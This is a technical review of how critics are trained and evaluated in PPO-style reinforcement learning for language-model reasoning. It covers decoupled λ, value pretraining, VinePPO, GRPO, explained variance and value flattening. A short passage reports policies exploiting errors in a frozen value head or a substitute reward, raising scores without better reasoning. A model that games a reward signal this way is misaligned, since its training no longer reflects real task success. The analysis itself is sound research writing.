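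Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the actual outcome counts at full weight in the target for every position. These targets are noisier, but fitting them is an ordinary regression problem, and the critic can average out the noise over many examples. For the policy's advantages they kept a λ below 1, because they expected noise to do more damage there. They call this use of separate λ values decoupled GAE. Their full method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), adds value pretraining.

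### Does any value function leave the gradient unbiased?

The paper also offers a proof that the split is safe, in that "an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient. The proof rewrites the advantage as a weighted mix of returns, minus the critic's score before the token. Each return covers a certain number of tokens, then adds the critic's score at the end of them. The proof drops the subtracted score because it is only a baseline.

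That step is correct, but it covers only one of the places where the critic appears. The returns also contain the critic's scores for later partial solutions. Those scores depend on the chosen token, so errors in them can bias the gradient. This is how the critic in the earlier example came to favour stopping.

The claim therefore holds for an arbitrary value function only at λ = 1. With a lower λ, the gradient is unbiased if the critic is exact, as *Le Critique* also points out. The proof establishes only that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's does not in itself introduce bias. The collapse described at the start of the paper is evidence against the broader claim, since the value function there was a copied reward model and, with a λ of 0.95, it seems to have driven the policy toward short answers.

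### The pretraining procedure and its results

Value pretraining is meant to make the critic's scores accurate before they can influence the policy. Yuan and colleagues freeze the policy, have it generate answers continuously, and train the critic on their final rewards with λ = 1. They stop when the value loss and the explained variance have settled, save the critic, and use it to start reinforcement learning. The paper gives the stopping criterion as "sufficiently low values" of both measures, but explained variance should be high in a good critic. With the pretrained critic, answer length no longer collapsed.

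The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the scores moving into the right range, which a brief warm-up also achieves. They interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. The loss curve alone cannot confirm this, because the critic could also lower its loss by recognising difficult problems or memorising answers. Better evidence comes from the policies. The researchers started reinforcement learning from critics with 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining and compared the policies after 100 further steps:

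| Test | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt (%) | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA (%) | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces (%) | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a source of programming problems. All four measures improved between 50 and 100 steps, so the slow phase seems useful. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower result at 150 steps to possible overfitting. But only the single-attempt AIME score dropped, while the others stayed level or rose slightly. Each setting also has only one result and no error margin, so the case for overfitting is weak.

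In longer runs with a context of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO reached 5.6% on AIME, VC-PPO without the separate λ 29.4%, and the full method 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8%. It is easy to misread the middle figure. Another test in the paper varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME, single attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
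| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The 29.4% matches the last row, so "without the separate λ" apparently means a λ of 1 for both networks, not 0.95. The 41.9% matches a policy λ of 0.99. The 12.5-point gap therefore measures the benefit of a policy λ slightly below 1 with a pretrained critic, not the harm from a fading reward in the critic's targets. The increase from 5.6% to 29.4% does not isolate the effect of value pretraining either, because λ changed at the same time.

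### A λ that depends on length

*VAPO* provides cleaner comparisons. Its authors combined seven changes to PPO, again with Qwen2.5-32B and a critic that started from a reward model, and then removed the changes one at a time. Value pretraining lasted 50 steps. The scores are average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems over 32 attempts:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
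| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

Without value pretraining, the policy collapsed much as it did under plain PPO, even with the other six changes in place. This is the strongest evidence that the critic's starting point was a main cause of the failure. But the critic in this test was copied from a reward model, so the result does not show how much a critic with a random head would lose without pretraining. The three removals in the table lowered the score by 49, 27 and 15 points. These add up to 91, far more than the 55 points between plain PPO and the full method. The changes evidently depend on one another, so we cannot assign a fixed share of the improvement to any of them.

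The length-dependent λ applies only to the policy's advantages:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × length)

A 1,000-token answer gets a λ of 0.98, and an 8,000-token answer gets a λ of 0.9975. The weights on the temporal-difference errors then add up to about 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so each advantage in a longer answer draws on a longer stretch of the text that follows.

Even with the formula, the actual reward's weight at the first token of any long answer is only about e^−20, or two billionths. Early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic, which is acceptable only if the critic is good.

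Two papers from 2026 give the reward far more weight. Shen and colleagues use the same formula with 1.5 in place of 0.05, so the reward has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token. *Le Critique* uses a λ of 0.999888, which gives the reward a weight of about 0.4 after 8,192 tokens. That setting clearly outperformed λ = 1 on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, although each setting was run only twice. *Le Critique* warns that a coarse search over λ can easily miss this narrow range. For example, a test of 0.95 against 1.0 compares a setting that nearly ignores the reward with one that does not use the critic's later scores.

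### How much warm-up is enough

Recent work often uses much less pretraining. The critics in *Le Critique* start with a random head and receive 20 updates before the policy begins to change. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave every critic they compared 50 pretraining steps, including those in their own method, πPPO.

Step counts are hard to compare because the amount of data per step varies widely. *Le Critique* uses batches of 64 or 128 answers, so 20 updates use about 1,300 or 2,600 answers. Liang and colleagues generate 2,048 answers per step in their main training. At that rate, 50 steps would use more than 100,000 answers.

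These warm-ups seem to prevent a collapse without making the critic especially useful. Liang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, after 50 steps of pretraining, with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. With a four-billion-parameter policy, PPO averaged 43.5% and GRPO 45.2%. With an eight-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 47.9% and 48.3%. The PPO critic's explained variance was 0.446 with the smaller policy and 0.564 with the larger one.

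Early errors can also do lasting harm when λ is 1 and the critic only adds noise. In *Le Critique*, policies with an ordinary critic did worse on Sudoku than policies that used the group average as a baseline. A mixed baseline, which began with the group average and shifted weight toward the critic as the critic's predictions improved, recovered much of the loss. By the end of training, the mixed baseline gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, so the critic had become useful there. *Le Critique* hypothesizes that the inaccurate critic had slowed the policy's early progress and that the delay compounded.

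Pan and colleagues compared two remedies for an untrained critic in *EVPO*, using the grid puzzles Sokoban and FrozenLake. The first was a conventional warm-up that trained only the critic for 200 steps. In the second, the policy started learning at once but used the batch's average reward in place of the critic's scores for the first 50 or 25 steps, while the critic trained. Both remedies improved on unmodified PPO, so a policy can be protected from a new critic either by pretraining the critic or by ignoring its scores until it has learned something.

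### How long a pretrained critic remains valid

A critic pretrained on a frozen policy learns that policy's values, which become outdated as the policy improves. In Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, the share of answers longer than 24,000 tokens that were correct rose from 5.0% under the initial policy to 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy would correctly score very long answers as likely failures, but those scores would be far too low for the later policy.

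How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose the policy's chance of success from some partial solution rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the critic's score stays at 0.3. At λ = 1, the average gradient is still correct, but the update is noisier: the mean squared advantage is 0.33 instead of the 0.24 that an up-to-date critic would give. At a lower λ, outdated scores can also change the average gradient's direction if some continuations have improved more than others.

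One remedy is more varied pretraining data. Shen and colleagues trained one critic on answers from policies of different strengths and another only on the initial policy's answers. Early in reinforcement learning, the first critic had higher explained variance and lower loss, but the gap narrowed as the second learned from new answers. The policy trained with the first critic improved faster and finished higher. The two sets of answers also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole advantage.

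Mixed data can also bias a critic's estimates. Suppose a weak policy succeeds from a partial solution 20% of the time and a strong one 90%. A critic trained equally on both, with nothing in its input to distinguish them, will learn 55%, which is too high for the weak policy and too low for the strong one. Mixed data gives the critic a broader starting point, but it still needs outcomes from the current policy.

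Most methods therefore keep training the critic, and train it faster than the policy. Shen and colleagues use a learning rate five times the policy's and go through each batch twice. *T1* uses a learning rate fifteen times the policy's. In that project's trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from ten to twenty increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11. None of these studies measures how long a critic would stay accurate without further updates, and a fixed number of steps would not apply to other projects because policies change at different speeds.

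### Freezing the value model

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the value model first and freeze it before training the policy. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, is meant for chatbots that learn from a fixed set of human or AI preferences. They train the value model on scored responses that many different language models wrote to the same prompts. The model also takes as input examples of a policy's other answers, to indicate how that policy behaves. When training the policy, they use the value model's output directly as the advantage, with no other reward.

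Starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, the method scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 36.3 for PPO. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the Llama3-8B base model themselves before reinforcement learning, the two methods were almost equal, at 11.8 and 11.7. Training took 30–45% less time and used 30–40% less memory.

Huang and colleagues justify the frozen model with two arguments. The first is that a reward is largely independent of the policy, since a response is equally good whoever wrote it. This is reasonable for finished responses, but the value of an unfinished one depends on which policy will finish it. The second is that nothing new can be learned during reinforcement learning if all the feedback was collected beforehand. They support this with a proof that a frozen value model and a conventional reward model with a critic lead to nearly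 the same gradients. The proof assumes that both sets of values are close to the true ones for the policy being trained, which may not hold once the policy moves away from the pretraining data. The second argument fails in mathematics, because the checker provides new information with every answer.

They also compared the frozen model with the critic from a finished PPO run. On test data from the pretraining collection, the frozen model was 68.1% accurate and the PPO critic 60.6%. On prompts from another collection, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. This second test changed the prompts but did not track the value of partial answers as one policy improved. The policy had also trained on only 10,000 prompts, which limits how much it could have changed. The authors warn that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest updating the value model from time to time.

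Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, had the opposite experience. Their policy, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, performs six "latent" steps instead of writing out its reasoning. In each step, it feeds its last internal vector back to itself as input. It then writes the answer. They trained a value head to predict from these vectors whether the answer would be correct, then adjusted the policy to maximize the head's predictions.

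When Özeren and Assenmacher kept updating the head during this second stage, both losses fluctuated, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% before. They then froze the head. Training became smooth and the predicted rewards rose steadily, but accuracy still did not improve. They give two reasons: the fixed head became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy exploited the head's errors instead of reasoning better. They do not separate the two effects.

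The design made exploitation unusually easy because the head is a single linear layer that reads the policy's own internal vectors. The policy can raise its score by shifting those vectors in the direction of the head's weights, whether or not the answer improves. In Huang and colleagues' method, a separate network scores the response, and the policy can influence the score only through the tokens it writes. That network was also trained on responses from many models. These differences, along with the very different tasks, may explain why one frozen value model helped and the other did not.

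Both studies use the value model in place of a reward, so its errors become part of what the policy is trained to maximise. *Unlocking the Critic* shows how errors in a substitute reward can build up in mathematics. The experiment took a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run, froze the critic, calibrated its scores, and continued training with those scores as the only reward. The policy at first outperformed one trained on real rewards, but then lost the gain. When each score was converted to a pass or fail, the policy matched ordinary PPO, probably because a policy gains nothing from raising a score that is already above the pass mark and so has less to exploit.

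## Why a settled value loss does not guarantee correct ranking

Suppose a policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. In each problem, it chooses equally often between two next steps. Their values are 0.95 and 0.85 in the easy problem, and 0.15 and 0.05 in the hard one. A critic that predicts only each problem's average scores both steps at 0.9 in the easy problem and at 0.1 in the hard one. An exact critic gives each step its true value.

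| | Averages-only critic | Exact critic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value loss | 0.0900 | 0.0875 |
| Explained variance against outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Explained variance against true values | 0.985 | 1 |
| How often it picks the better step | 50% | 100% |

The outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The difference between the problems accounts for 0.16 of this, the difference between the steps for 0.0025, and chance for the remaining 0.0875. Training can bring the loss down from 0.25 to 0.09 by fitting the problem averages alone. Learning the steps perfectly would lower it by only another 0.0025, which is about the uncertainty in the average loss even with 9,000 independent answers. The loss would therefore look settled even if the critic could not rank any two steps.

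This matters little in PPO with λ = 1, where the averages-only critic is nearly as good a baseline as the exact one. Its advantages have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.0875 for the exact critic. At λ = 0, however, the policy cannot learn which step to prefer, because the critic's score is the same after both. A search that relied on these scores would have to choose between them at random.

### What explained variance does measure

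*Le Critique* points out that, at λ = 1, explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. Pan and colleagues derive what its sign means. Let P be the variance of the true values, E the variance of the critic's errors and N the part of the outcome variance due to chance. Then

explained variance = (P − E) / (P + N)

For the averages-only critic, this is (0.1625 − 0.0025) / 0.25 = 0.64. The result is positive, and the critic is a better baseline than a constant, only when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do.

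EVPO applies this test during training. It calculates explained variance among several answers to the same problem, then uses the critic's scores as the baseline if the result is positive and the average reward of those answers otherwise. On Sokoban, the best success rate was 60% for EVPO, 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics, the figures were 41.6%, 37.3% and 37.9% respectively, but the test had only 32 problems, so a four-point gap is uncertain.

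Comparing answers to the same problem removes the part of a critic's score that comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. In the example, the averages-only critic scores zero within each problem, and the exact critic scores only about 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a small group of answers. The paper proves that its rule gives advantages no noisier than the better of the two baselines, but the proof requires the true sign of the explained variance, and an estimate from a batch may have the wrong sign.

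High explained variance can coincide with useful step-by-step credit. In *Knowing When to Ask*, a method that assigned credit to separate segments of a response overtook ordinary PPO when explained variance on held-out data first passed 0.60. This happened after about 100 training steps with one model and 150 with a smaller one. But 0.60 is not a general threshold, since the averages-only critic exceeds it with no information about reasoning steps.

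*Unlocking the Critic* shows how much of a real critic's apparent skill can come from recognising which problems are difficult. After the critic had read only 256 tokens of each answer, its overall AUC, which also compares attempts at different problems, was 0.958. Its AUC among attempts at the same problem was near chance at that point and reached 0.84 only at 4,096 tokens.

This critic did learn to rank attempts. Its within-problem AUC on full answers rose from 0.765 to 0.842 over training, compared with 0.583 for preferring shorter answers. AUC correlated with explained variance, but only in a single run where both improved with training, so the correlation does not show how well a critic with a given explained variance would rank attempts in another run.

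### A well-fitted critic that ranked steps near chance

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested step ranking directly in *VinePPO* (ICML 2025). Their largest policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they fine-tuned on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then trained with PPO. They searched over the main settings, including values of λ from 0.95 to 1, and chose λ = 1. They trained on the problem set eight times, with eight answers per problem each time.

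The critics looked well trained, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. The paper calculates this against true values estimated by sampling, not against single outcomes. By that definition, the averages-only critic in the example would score 0.985, higher than any of the real critics. A score of 0.8 also allows large errors. If the true values have a variance of 0.15, that score means a mean squared error of 0.03 and a typical error of 0.17.

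For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and its accuracy improved only slightly. The best step was the one with the highest value as estimated from 256 continuations. Shan and colleagues later found a similar weakness in a conventional critic, whose accuracy fell toward chance as the number of candidates grew.

Near-ties among the candidates do not fully explain this result. On the same test, estimates from only nine continuations per step identified the best candidate with high accuracy, so at least some of the differences were large enough to detect. Exact ties may have raised that accuracy, since steps that always lead to success would all score nine out of nine.

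The critic's absolute accuracy was better than its ranking. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and gradually rose to 65%, compared with 70–90% for the nine-continuation estimates. These accurate estimates must be mostly for partial solutions whose outcome is nearly certain. If the true value is exactly 0.5, nine continuations cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. A critic can also score well on this measure by identifying problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. When this critic was wrong, it often gave high scores to partial solutions with almost no chance of success and low scores to promising ones.

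The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues hypothesise that the critic can rely on memorisation in early steps, which resemble the training data, but has to generalise in later steps, which vary more. Consistent with this, when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes answers more varied, PPO training diverged, while training with sampled estimates benefited.

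A critic could also produce this pattern without memorisation. At the start of a problem, the true value is the problem's average success rate. As a solution proceeds, its value moves away from that average toward 0 or 1, so a critic that kept repeating the average would become less accurate with every step, even on problems it had never seen. The error curve alone cannot distinguish this explanation from memorisation. The next section examines why critics produce such flat estimates.

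One remedy is to train the critic to rank. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tried this with critics trained on Monte Carlo values, adding a penalty whenever the critic failed to score the better of two partial solutions at least 0.05 above the worse one. The penalty made no measurable difference to how well the critics picked out important steps. However, the two partial solutions in each pair ended at different points in the same response, so the experiment does not rule out gains from training on alternative next steps.

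### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

VinePPO keeps PPO's update rule but removes the critic. It divides each answer into reasoning steps, using line breaks for simple problems and punctuation outside formulas for harder ones. After each step, the current policy writes nine continuations, which are used to estimate the value at that point. The step's advantage is the change in the Monte Carlo value estimate from before the step to after it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. VinePPO does not train the policy on the continuations themselves.

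In one of the paper's examples, a solution finds the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and all the others have zero. In another, the policy has to find g(4) from a formula for g(f(x)). It computes f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4, and that step has an advantage of −0.6.

The advantages also show noise. In a routine addition of fractions, one correct step has an advantage of −0.3 and the next has +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues judge neither to be especially wrong or insightful. A single low estimate between the two steps would produce this pattern, because the program adds that estimate when it computes the first advantage and subtracts it when it computes the second.

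VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both policies, on MATH and on simpler school problems. Accuracy also improved as the researchers raised the number of continuations from one to three to nine. Each training step took longer, but training needed fewer steps to match PPO's best result on MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per PPO step | 80 s | 312 s |
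| Time per VinePPO step | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |

Removing the critic also saved 112 GB of GPU memory for the seven-billion-parameter model.

The critic's poor ranking probably did not mislead PPO, because at λ = 1 the critic's errors mainly add noise. VinePPO changed how the advantage is calculated as well as where the values come from. It compares the estimates before and after a step, whereas PPO at λ = 1 subtracts an estimate from the final reward. Once a solution is certain to succeed, both of VinePPO's estimates are 1 and the remaining steps receive no credit. Under PPO, an inaccurate critic would keep giving those steps arbitrary advantages. VinePPO's improvement is therefore better evidence that less noisy step-by-step credit helps training than that the critic's misranking harmed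 it.

The extra sampling is harder to justify for long answers. Continuations from points spread evenly through an answer average about half its length, so sampling nine after each of ten steps generates about 45 times as much text as the answer itself. With 100 steps, the factor is about 450. The experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, but many current reasoning models write answers ten or more times longer.

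### What GRPO gives up

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem, needs neither the critic nor the extra continuations. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO computes an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. It then gives every token in a correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. The group average serves as a baseline, like a critic that predicts only each problem's average, but requires no second network. If a trained critic adds little beyond this average, GRPO loses little by omitting the critic, which may be why the two methods often perform similarly.

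GRPO does not estimate the value of individual steps. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out that a flawed step in an answer that happens to be correct gets the full positive advantage. This partly corrects itself over many answers, because a harmful step appears more often in failed answers than in successful ones, but the policy needs more data to learn that the step is harmful than it would with accurate step values. If all the answers in a group fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

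### Checking a critic's preferences against real outcomes

Some recent methods test a critic's comparisons before using them. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* does this throughout training, for an agent in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science tasks). The method, WM-PPO, adds a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will display after an action. At each point, the policy proposes four actions, the world model predicts their results, and the critic scores them. Training then makes the highest-scored action more probable.

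Even before this training, the critic ordered pairs more accurately when the difference between the two scores was larger. In the paper's first test, the critic ordered 53% of pairs correctly when the difference was in the smaller half, and 71% when it was in the top quarter. The median difference was only 0.008.

During training, the agent plays each task once from start to finish, then returns to three randomly chosen points and tries a different action. Both versions run to the end, so the program can check whether the action with the higher score had the better outcome. It sorts the comparisons into three groups by the difference in score, split at the median and the 80th percentile. The results from the last four rounds determine how strongly each group influences training. If the higher-scoring actions in a group have not led to better outcomes, that group has no influence.

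The table shows how often the preferred action succeeded when exactly one of the two did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Environment and training rounds | Small difference | Medium difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 13–24 | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| ScienceWorld, 25–36 | 48% | 58% | 82% |
| ScienceWorld, 37–48 | 49% | 58% | 88% |
| ScienceWorld, 49–60 | 55% | 58% | 84% |
| ALFWorld, 13–24 | 51% | 61% | 66% |
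| ALFWorld, 25–36 | 49% | 52% | 64% |
| ALFWorld, 37–55 | 56% | 44% | 60% |

The high ScienceWorld figures overstate the critic's contribution. When the world model predicts that an action will end the task, the program uses a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure instead of the critic's estimate. Late in training, comparisons involving such a prediction were right 95% of the time. When both actions left the task unfinished, the comparison depended on the critic and was right 62% of the time, or 67% for large differences. ALFWorld does not signal when a task has ended, so every comparison there depended on the critic, and even those with large differences were right only 60–66% of the time.

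These percentages also depend on luck in the outcomes. If two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and exactly one succeeds, it is the better action only 69% of the time, so an exact critic would score 69% on such pairs. A score of 62% can mean that the critic makes mistakes, that the real differences are small, or both.

WM-PPO also trains the critic to match its own average score for the four predicted results. In ScienceWorld, explained variance late in training was 0.49 with this additional target and 0.30 without it. Accuracy on comparisons that the critic decided was 62% with the target and 55% without it. Ranking improved along with explained variance here, but the gain in ranking was modest.

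Filtering the comparisons seems to have helped the policy. On ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded on 54.9% of test tasks when real outcomes set each group's influence, 48.6% when training used only large differences, and 44.0% when all groups had full influence throughout. Ordinary PPO reached 40.5%. These are single runs, and the method works only where the program can return to an earlier point, which is often impossible for an agent that acts on the outside world.

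### Testing a signal before reinforcement learning

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tests its signals before any reinforcement learning. Its method trains without a critic by branching some answers partway through and comparing their results. A branch is informative only if the outcome is still open at that point, so the method needs a signal for where the value changes. Verified outcomes still determine the credit, so a poor signal wastes computation but does not reward the wrong step.

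The paper's main signals track changes in the model's current prediction of the answer. One is measured by interrupting the model at each line break, adding a prompt for the final answer, and recording the probabilities of the first answer token. A large change in these probabilities between two line breaks suggests that the text between them was important. Two other signals track similar changes in the model's internal activations.

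To test them, the researchers sampled one solution per problem from four models, on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. They estimated the value at up to 128 line breaks per solution, with 16 continuations each. Each signal then selected ten of these points, and straight lines between the selected values served as a reconstruction of the whole value curve. A smaller total error means that the signal found the main turning points. The AIME results, averaged over the four models, were:

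| Method of choosing points | Error |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 2.874 |
| Learned direction in the activations | 3.999 |
| Change in activations across layers | 4.061 |
| Rating of each step by GPT-5.5 | 4.069 |
| Prompting for the answer | 4.071 |
| Line breaks without further information | 4.089 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 4.100 |
| Random | 4.168 |

In all eight combinations of model and test, one of the new signals ranked first, but which one varied. The margins were small. On AIME, the best signal closed 13% of the gap between random selection and the best possible choice, and prompting for the answer closed 7%. Uncertainty about the next token, which several earlier methods use, did no better than line breaks. The best possible choice is an unrealistically strict standard, because the calculation selects points using the same noisy estimates that those points are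 then used to reconstruct.

Noise also affects the paper's leading example, a long solution to a 2025 AIME problem. Ten points chosen by prompting for the answer captured a total value change of 1.56, compared with 0.44 for ten points chosen by token uncertainty. But near a value of 0.8, the difference between two estimates, each from 16 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.14. Ten such differences would add up to about 1.1 in absolute terms even if the value never changed. The example mainly shows that prompting chose points where the outcome was still undecided, while six of the ten points chosen by token uncertainty came after success was assured.

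The benefit in reinforcement learning varied by model. With OLMo-3-7B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 23.3% with branch points chosen by prompting, 20.7% with branch points chosen by token uncertainty and 19.5% with branching at the midpoint. With Qwen3-4B, the three results were 28.7%, 28.7% and 28.6%. The paper attributes the lack of gain with Qwen3-4B to a lack of variety among the branches. In a small test with a trained Qwen policy, 63% of new branches reached the same final answer as the original solution, so even a well-chosen branch point often produced no difference in answers to learn from.

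## Why critics miss changes within a single response

A critic that predicts a problem's average success rate at every token can have a low value loss and still miss every mistake in a response. In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported that real PPO critics behave much like this, and named the problem Value Flattening.

### Flat estimates in a PPO run

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with λ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. They then compared the critic's estimates with Monte Carlo values for 64 responses, at every 5% of each response's length. The Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimates barely moved, and sometimes the estimates moved in the wrong direction. This happened at different stages of training and in both correct and incorrect responses.

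Li and colleagues also found that the critic got better during training at separating successful responses from failed ones, as measured by the AUC of its average estimate for each response. Over the same period, a smaller share of the variation in its estimates lay within responses rather than between them. This share can fall even if the estimates within a response don't become flatter. For example, if the variance within responses stays at 0.01 while the variance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.04, the share drops from 50% to 20%. The direct comparison with Monte Carlo values is therefore better evidence of flattening.

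Liang and colleagues also found this weakness. They estimated the Monte Carlo value of each partial solution from 256 continuations, then correlated changes in these values with changes in a PPO critic's estimates. The correlation was near zero for steps in which the policy analyses the problem or carries out a calculation, which made up about 90% of the steps tested. Yet near the end of a response, the same critic scored a partial solution from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 78% of the time.

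Li and colleagues studied flattening in FrozenLake, a grid maze where the true values are known and an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Movement is partly random, so the value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became less accurate and differed less between neighbouring cells. The experiment shows that flattening also occurs outside language models, but it does not isolate a cause. With fixed settings, the critic also gets less experience of each cell in a larger maze, and too little data would by itself make its estimates flatter.

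### One outcome shared by every position

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training target. With λ = 1, every position in a response has the same target, the outcome R. Let v(t) be the critic's estimate at position t and m the average estimate over the response. Each error then splits into two parts:

v(t) − R = (m − R) + (v(t) − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the response gives

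average of (v(t) − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (v(t) − m)²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the estimates within the response, so for a given average estimate, any variation along the response increases the loss. Li and colleagues call this an implicit variance penalty.

Suppose a successful response has estimates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 at three positions, for an average of 0.7. The loss is 0.11, of which 0.09 is the squared error of the average and 0.02 is the variance of the estimates. Replacing all three estimates with 0.7 would remove the variance and lower the loss to 0.09. If the response had failed, the same replacement would lower the loss from 0.51 to 0.49, so flat estimates fit this one response better whatever the outcome.

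It does not follow that flat estimates are best overall. Suppose 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 are the true values. The first position is the bare problem, the policy's first step is equally likely to raise the value to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, and its second step changes nothing. The critic would need a first estimate of 0.7 for the responses that go well and 0.3 for the others. But it scores the first position before the policy has taken either step, so it must give the same number in both cases. A completely flat critic can therefore do no better than 0.5 everywhere. Averaged over all responses, the losses are:

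| | Exact critic | Flat critic |
|---|---|---|
| (Average estimate − R)² | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Variance within the response | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The exact critic's variation adds 0.02 to its loss, but matching the outcomes more closely subtracts 0.08. The remaining loss of 0.19 comes entirely from chance and cannot be reduced. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' proof that, given enough samples, the true values minimise the squared error.

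The variance penalty thus comes from rewriting the ordinary loss, so it does not move a fully trained critic's estimates away from the true values. It matters when data is limited enough for the critic to memorise outcomes. A critic that recognises a response early on can output that response's outcome at every later position, which brings both terms of the loss close to zero on the training data and makes the estimates almost constant.

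DeepMind had a similar problem with AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, whose value network predicts the winner from a position. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), training on whole games made the network memorise them, because successive positions are strongly correlated. DeepMind instead had the program play 30 million games against itself and used one position from each, so the variance term is always zero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a game has about 200 positions, so 150,000 games would have supplied as many positions.

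### Similar gradients from neighbouring tokens

Neighbouring partial solutions in a response differ by one token, so a critic represents them almost identically. The gradient for the scalar head's weights is proportional to the error multiplied by this representation. Neighbouring positions also share R and have similar estimates, so their errors are similar and their gradients are nearly the same. Li and colleagues confirmed this in their PPO run, where the gradients stayed closely aligned throughout training and the alignment weakened as the distance between two positions grew. A critic therefore learns much less from thousands of tokens in one response than it would from thousands of separate examples.

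The similarity also makes a sudden change hard to represent. Suppose the representations just before and just after a mistake both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.99. The distance between them is 0.14. To give them estimates that differ by 0.9, the head's weight vector must have a length of at least 6.4, ten times what it would need if the representations were at right angles. Until the critic learns to represent the two texts differently, an update that raises the estimate before the mistake also raises the estimate after it by almost as much.

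### Training on three positions per response

Li and colleagues' correction is SParse Proximal Policy Optimization, or SP3O. The critic still scores every token, but the value loss is computed only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The rest of PPO stays the same.

To measure SP3O's effect on flattening, the researchers subtracted each response's average before comparing estimates with Monte Carlo values, so that only errors in the shape of the curve counted. SP3O reduced the mean squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, so most of the error remained. SP3O trains its critic at these three positions, and the gain between them may be smaller.

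The policies improved as well. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six tests of other kinds of reasoning:

| | Mathematics, 4B (%) | Other reasoning, 4B (%) | Mathematics, 8B (%) | Other reasoning, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 38.2 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| SP3O | 45.6 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 66.4 |

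The gain over PPO is about eight points in mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base but only two with Qwen3-8B-Base.

Further tests on the smaller model cast doubt on the explanation. Training on three, four or eight positions worked better than training on 16 or 64, which gave results close to those of ordinary PPO, although results varied noticeably between runs. This pattern fits both proposed causes. But when Li and colleagues chose the three positions at random, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below PPO, compared with 44.7% for positions at 20%, 50% and 80%.

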